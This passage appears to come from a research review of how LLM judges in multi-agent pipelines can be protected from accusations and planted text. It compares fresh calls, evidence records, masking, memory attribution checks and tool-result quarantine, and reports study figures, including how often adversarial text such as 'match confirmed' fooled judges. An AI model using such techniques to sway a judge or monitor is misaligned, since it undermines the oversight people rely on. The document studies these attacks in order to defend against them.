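No experiment has tested this sequence with accusations. Brown and colleagues' paired runs roughly indicate how often the two verdicts would differ, although their cued judge never saw its own uncued verdict. The contradicting note changed 45% of Opus's verdicts and 16% of Sonnet's. When the verdicts differed, the one made without the note was right 66% of the time for Opus and 49% for Sonnet. For Sonnet, always keeping the original verdict would therefore be no better than chance. Sending these cases to a person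 or running another test would make more sense.

A rule for when to change the verdict is also hard to write. A system that accepted only decisive new checks would lose about two thirds of the corrections that the note produced across the four judges. Also accepting a second look at evidence the judge already had would keep another 38% of the corrections, bringing the total to most of them, but it would let in harmful reversals like the one over the name of the Chinese fiddle.

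The second step should probably be a new call rather than a follow-up message, because the models Kim and Khashabi tested gave up fewer correct answers when they saw both arguments side by side in a new prompt.

Some systems don't let the judge revise its answer. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), a judge writes its own answer before it sees a candidate, then accepts the candidate only if the two match. On a task that the judge couldn't solve, this made outcomes worse in both runs. In one run, the optimization process converged on the judge's own answer, so the candidates ended up exactly as accurate as that answer. Early commitment prevents a candidate from persuading the judge, but it also prevents the judge from correcting its mistakes. The experiment tested answers to a task, not verdicts, and didn't include accusations.

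### Extracting the evidence before deciding

A pipeline can split the judge's work into two calls. The first reads the material and records the relevant evidence without giving a verdict. The second sees only that record and gives the verdict. If the record leaves out B's accusation, the second call never sees it.

*Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026) tested this arrangement on 1,500 pairs of answers for which people had already stated a preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 compared the answers using four procedures. The table shows how often the models agreed with the human preference and how many tokens Sonnet wrote per judgement.

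| Procedure | Calls | Agreement, Sonnet 4.5 | Agreement, GPT-5 | Tokens, Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparison | 1 | 75.3% | 75.8% | 1,279 |
| Evidence and verdict together | 1 | 76.0% | 75.6% | 1,864 |
| Evidence record, then verdict | 2 | 71.7% | 70.0% | 4,183 |
| Separate record for each answer, then verdict | 3 | 67.3% | 69.2% | 6,825 |

Asking for evidence didn't reduce agreement with human preferences, but agreement fell when the deciding call could no longer see the original answers. The verdicts also became less stable. When the answers switched places, Sonnet changed its verdict in 18.9% of cases with an evidence record, compared with 10.9% in an ordinary comparison. Singh attributes the loss to distinctions that the record omits and the deciding call can't recover. This is plausible, but the procedure also added a call and separated the two stages, so the experiment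 can't show which change caused the loss. Human preferences can also be wrong, so lower agreement doesn't necessarily mean worse verdicts.

These prompts contained no accusations, and the method seems poorly suited to handling accusations. If the extracting call reads B's note, the accusation can enter the record as a finding. A claim from a supposed expert led Sonnet to fill in most of the blanks in Brown and colleagues' list of errors, which was much like an evidence record. If the extracting call doesn't read the note, an ordinary fresh call would keep the accusation out just as well and could still read A's work. Singh recommends giving the deciding call both the record and the source, but for C the source would have to be a copy without the accusation.

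Even when the record is good, the verdict may not follow from it. One claim in Xu's study was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted the claim in general but qualified this for patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel read both parts and answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96, although "conflicting" was available and the prompt explained when to use it.

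Xu then asked the individual judges, in a new conversation, whether the evidence had two sides. Two judges gave answers that passed validity checks set in advance. They said yes for about two thirds of the conflicting claims on which they had taken a side, and for less than 12% of the claims on which taking a side was right. This shows that a judge can often recognize a conflict when asked about it directly, yet give a verdict that doesn't reflect it. Because the question came in a separate call, the result doesn't show that the judges ruled against evidence they had just listed.

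Xu also had judges break down the decision themselves. This reduced the errors, but partly because the judges started calling one-sided evidence conflicting. (Nobody has independently confirmed the dataset's "conflicting" labels, so the error rates depend on them.)

For C, this suggests using one call to ask whether the log contradicts B and another to ask for the verdict. A program could then hold back any verdict that conflicts with the answer about the log. This check would catch some cases of over-trust, such as the one in which the judge counted all 200 rows and still deferred to the expert, but it wouldn't determine which answer was right.

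### Masking the accusation

When an accusation is mixed into a long log, a developer may need to mask it by having a model or program remove it and pass on the rest. Masking works only if it removes the accusation and keeps the evidence.

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, studied this problem with citations that make an answer look well supported, rather than with accusations. They built 100 pairs in which both answers reached the correct conclusion, but the one with more visible citations left out a step of the argument. Two people independently preferred the plainer, more complete answer in 91 pairs.

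The researchers first tried giving the judges instructions. When told to put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the better answer 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash did so 79.0% of the time. Under the strictest version, which required a tie when the conclusions were equally correct, these two judges chose the better answer only 11–15% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 2% of the time. The judges no longer favored citations, but their verdicts also no longer reflected a real difference in quality. A simple accuracy test would have missed this, because the judges still chose the right answer at least 93% of the time when the other was plainly wrong.

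In masking, one call rewrote each answer without its citation display, and another compared the rewritten versions. A rewrite that kept only what mattered for correctness could lose differences in quality. A rewrite that recorded missing steps, unsupported claims and the completeness of the argument brought the rate of correct choices back to between 96.5% and 100%, depending on the judge. This method used about four times as many tokens as a single call. The rewriting call also did some of the judging, since it had to notice which steps were missing, so the improvement didn't come entirely from the comparison.

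An accusation is harder to mask than a citation because evidence of fault can look like an accusation. "Model A falsified the result" is a charge, while "three tests failed" is an observation that C needs. A filter that deletes every negative statement would make C more lenient towards bad work. The filter should keep what B observed and remove what B concluded:

- **Before:** "Model A falsified the timing result. Line 12 of the log shows 9.6 seconds, and the report claims 4.1."
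- **After:** "Line 12 of the log shows 9.6 seconds, and the report claims 4.1."

The edited note still directs C's attention to a discrepancy, so some of B's influence remains. If the filter leaves an obvious gap, C may guess what it concealed, as the Supreme Court feared jurors would with a blanked-out name. A language model that does the masking has to read the accusation first, which might affect what it keeps, though nobody has measured that effect.

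### Summaries that lose the accuser

Rewriting can also strengthen an accusation. Suppose an agent system summarizes its log before C reads it, and "B says A falsified the result" becomes "A falsified the result". A filter that removes B's messages will then miss the claim, and C can't take B's track record into account. Losing the source may even give the claim more weight, as Brown and colleagues' comparison of sources suggested.

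*FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) describes how this happens in the memory systems that agents use to store information between tasks. In an invented example, an agent hears that "someone said Alice was promoted this morning". Its memory records that Alice became an administrator on a particular date, and the agent later gives her access she never had. A standard check for invented facts could miss the problem, because the claim itself came from the source.

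Kwon's program, also called FACTWASH, compares a stored memory with its source and flags missing attributions, lost expressions of doubt and several other changes. It looks for telltale words, which works well for negation but less well for attribution, because there are many ways to say that a claim came from someone else. On text that other researchers had annotated, its word list found 94% of negations in a mix of biomedical, encyclopedic and news writing, and 49% of attributions in political news. On a smaller sample, asking a language model about each sentence raised the figure for attributions from 45% to 60%. In Kwon's test of mem0, an existing memory system, the program flagged 5 of 8 memories made from uncertain hearsay.

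How often summaries lose the source depends on the material. According to Kwon, losing the source accounted for 55% of the bad memories from conversational hearsay but only 7% of those from business email. In one labeled set, 27 of the 29 bad memories added something that wasn't in the source. A check for missing attributions can't catch those additions, which could include an accusation that no agent ever made.

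A developer can avoid both problems by building C's prompt from the original log. If the log is too long to include, the summary should at least link each claim to its source message, so that a program or C itself can look it up.

### Marking the accusation as untrusted

The remaining option is to leave the accusation in the prompt but give it a low-ranking role, for example by presenting B's note as a tool result.

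Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, tested this idea with seven judges and three tasks. They put the text being judged either in an ordinary message or in the result of an invented tool call. Other models then searched for text that would win a favorable verdict without answering the question. They searched separately for each layout so that both faced similar pressure.

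Putting the planted text in a tool result made the judge easier to fool in 29 of the 60 comparisons and harder to fool in one, with no clear difference in the other 30. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded school mathematics, the text succeeded 66% of the time in a user message and 91% in a tool result. On the same task, a warning to distrust the text helped GPT-5.4 only when the text was in a user message. With the warning, the text succeeded 2% of the time in a user message and 63% in a tool result.

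The test didn't separate the effects of commands from those of claims. Successful attacks on the mathematics task usually repeated the desired verdict and added either a command or a claim such as "match confirmed". Gros and Gleave speculate that judges are more likely to accept such claims in tool results because tools are often a source of truth during training.

If so, the method is a poor defense against an accusation that contains no instructions, such as "Model A falsified the timing result," because a ranking of roles only specifies whose instructions the model should follow. Models also treat tool results as a source of facts, so putting the note there could make it more convincing. Brown and colleagues' comparison of positions can't settle this, because it didn't include tool results. Gros and Gleave's attacks were all meant to get a passing verdict, so a claim of failure might have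 a different effect.

### The methods compared

Only the fresh call has a direct test with accusations, and that is because experimenters needed it as a control.

| Method | What the judge sees | What it prevents | What it can lose | Tested on accusations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh call | The work and evidence, without the accusation | Direct influence on the verdict | True warnings, and evidence found only in the accuser's note | Yes, as the uncued run |
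| Panel | The same material as a single judge, with or without the accusation | Some random errors | Extra calls, with little protection if every member reads the accusation | Only as three runs of one judge, all with the note |
| Verdict recorded first | No accusation at first, then the accusation beside the saved verdict | Unnoticed changes to the verdict | An extra call, and corrections if the rule for revising is too strict | Not as a complete procedure |
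| Separate evidence record | Only the record from an earlier call | Direct exposure, if the record omits the accusation | Details that the record leaves out | No, only on ordinary comparisons of answers |
| Masking | An edited version of the material | Exposure to the charge itself | Evidence that the edit removes by mistake | No, only on citation display |
| Tool-result role | The full accusation, presented as tool output | Nothing reliably | Resistance to false claims, in some models | No, only on text that sought a favorable verdict |
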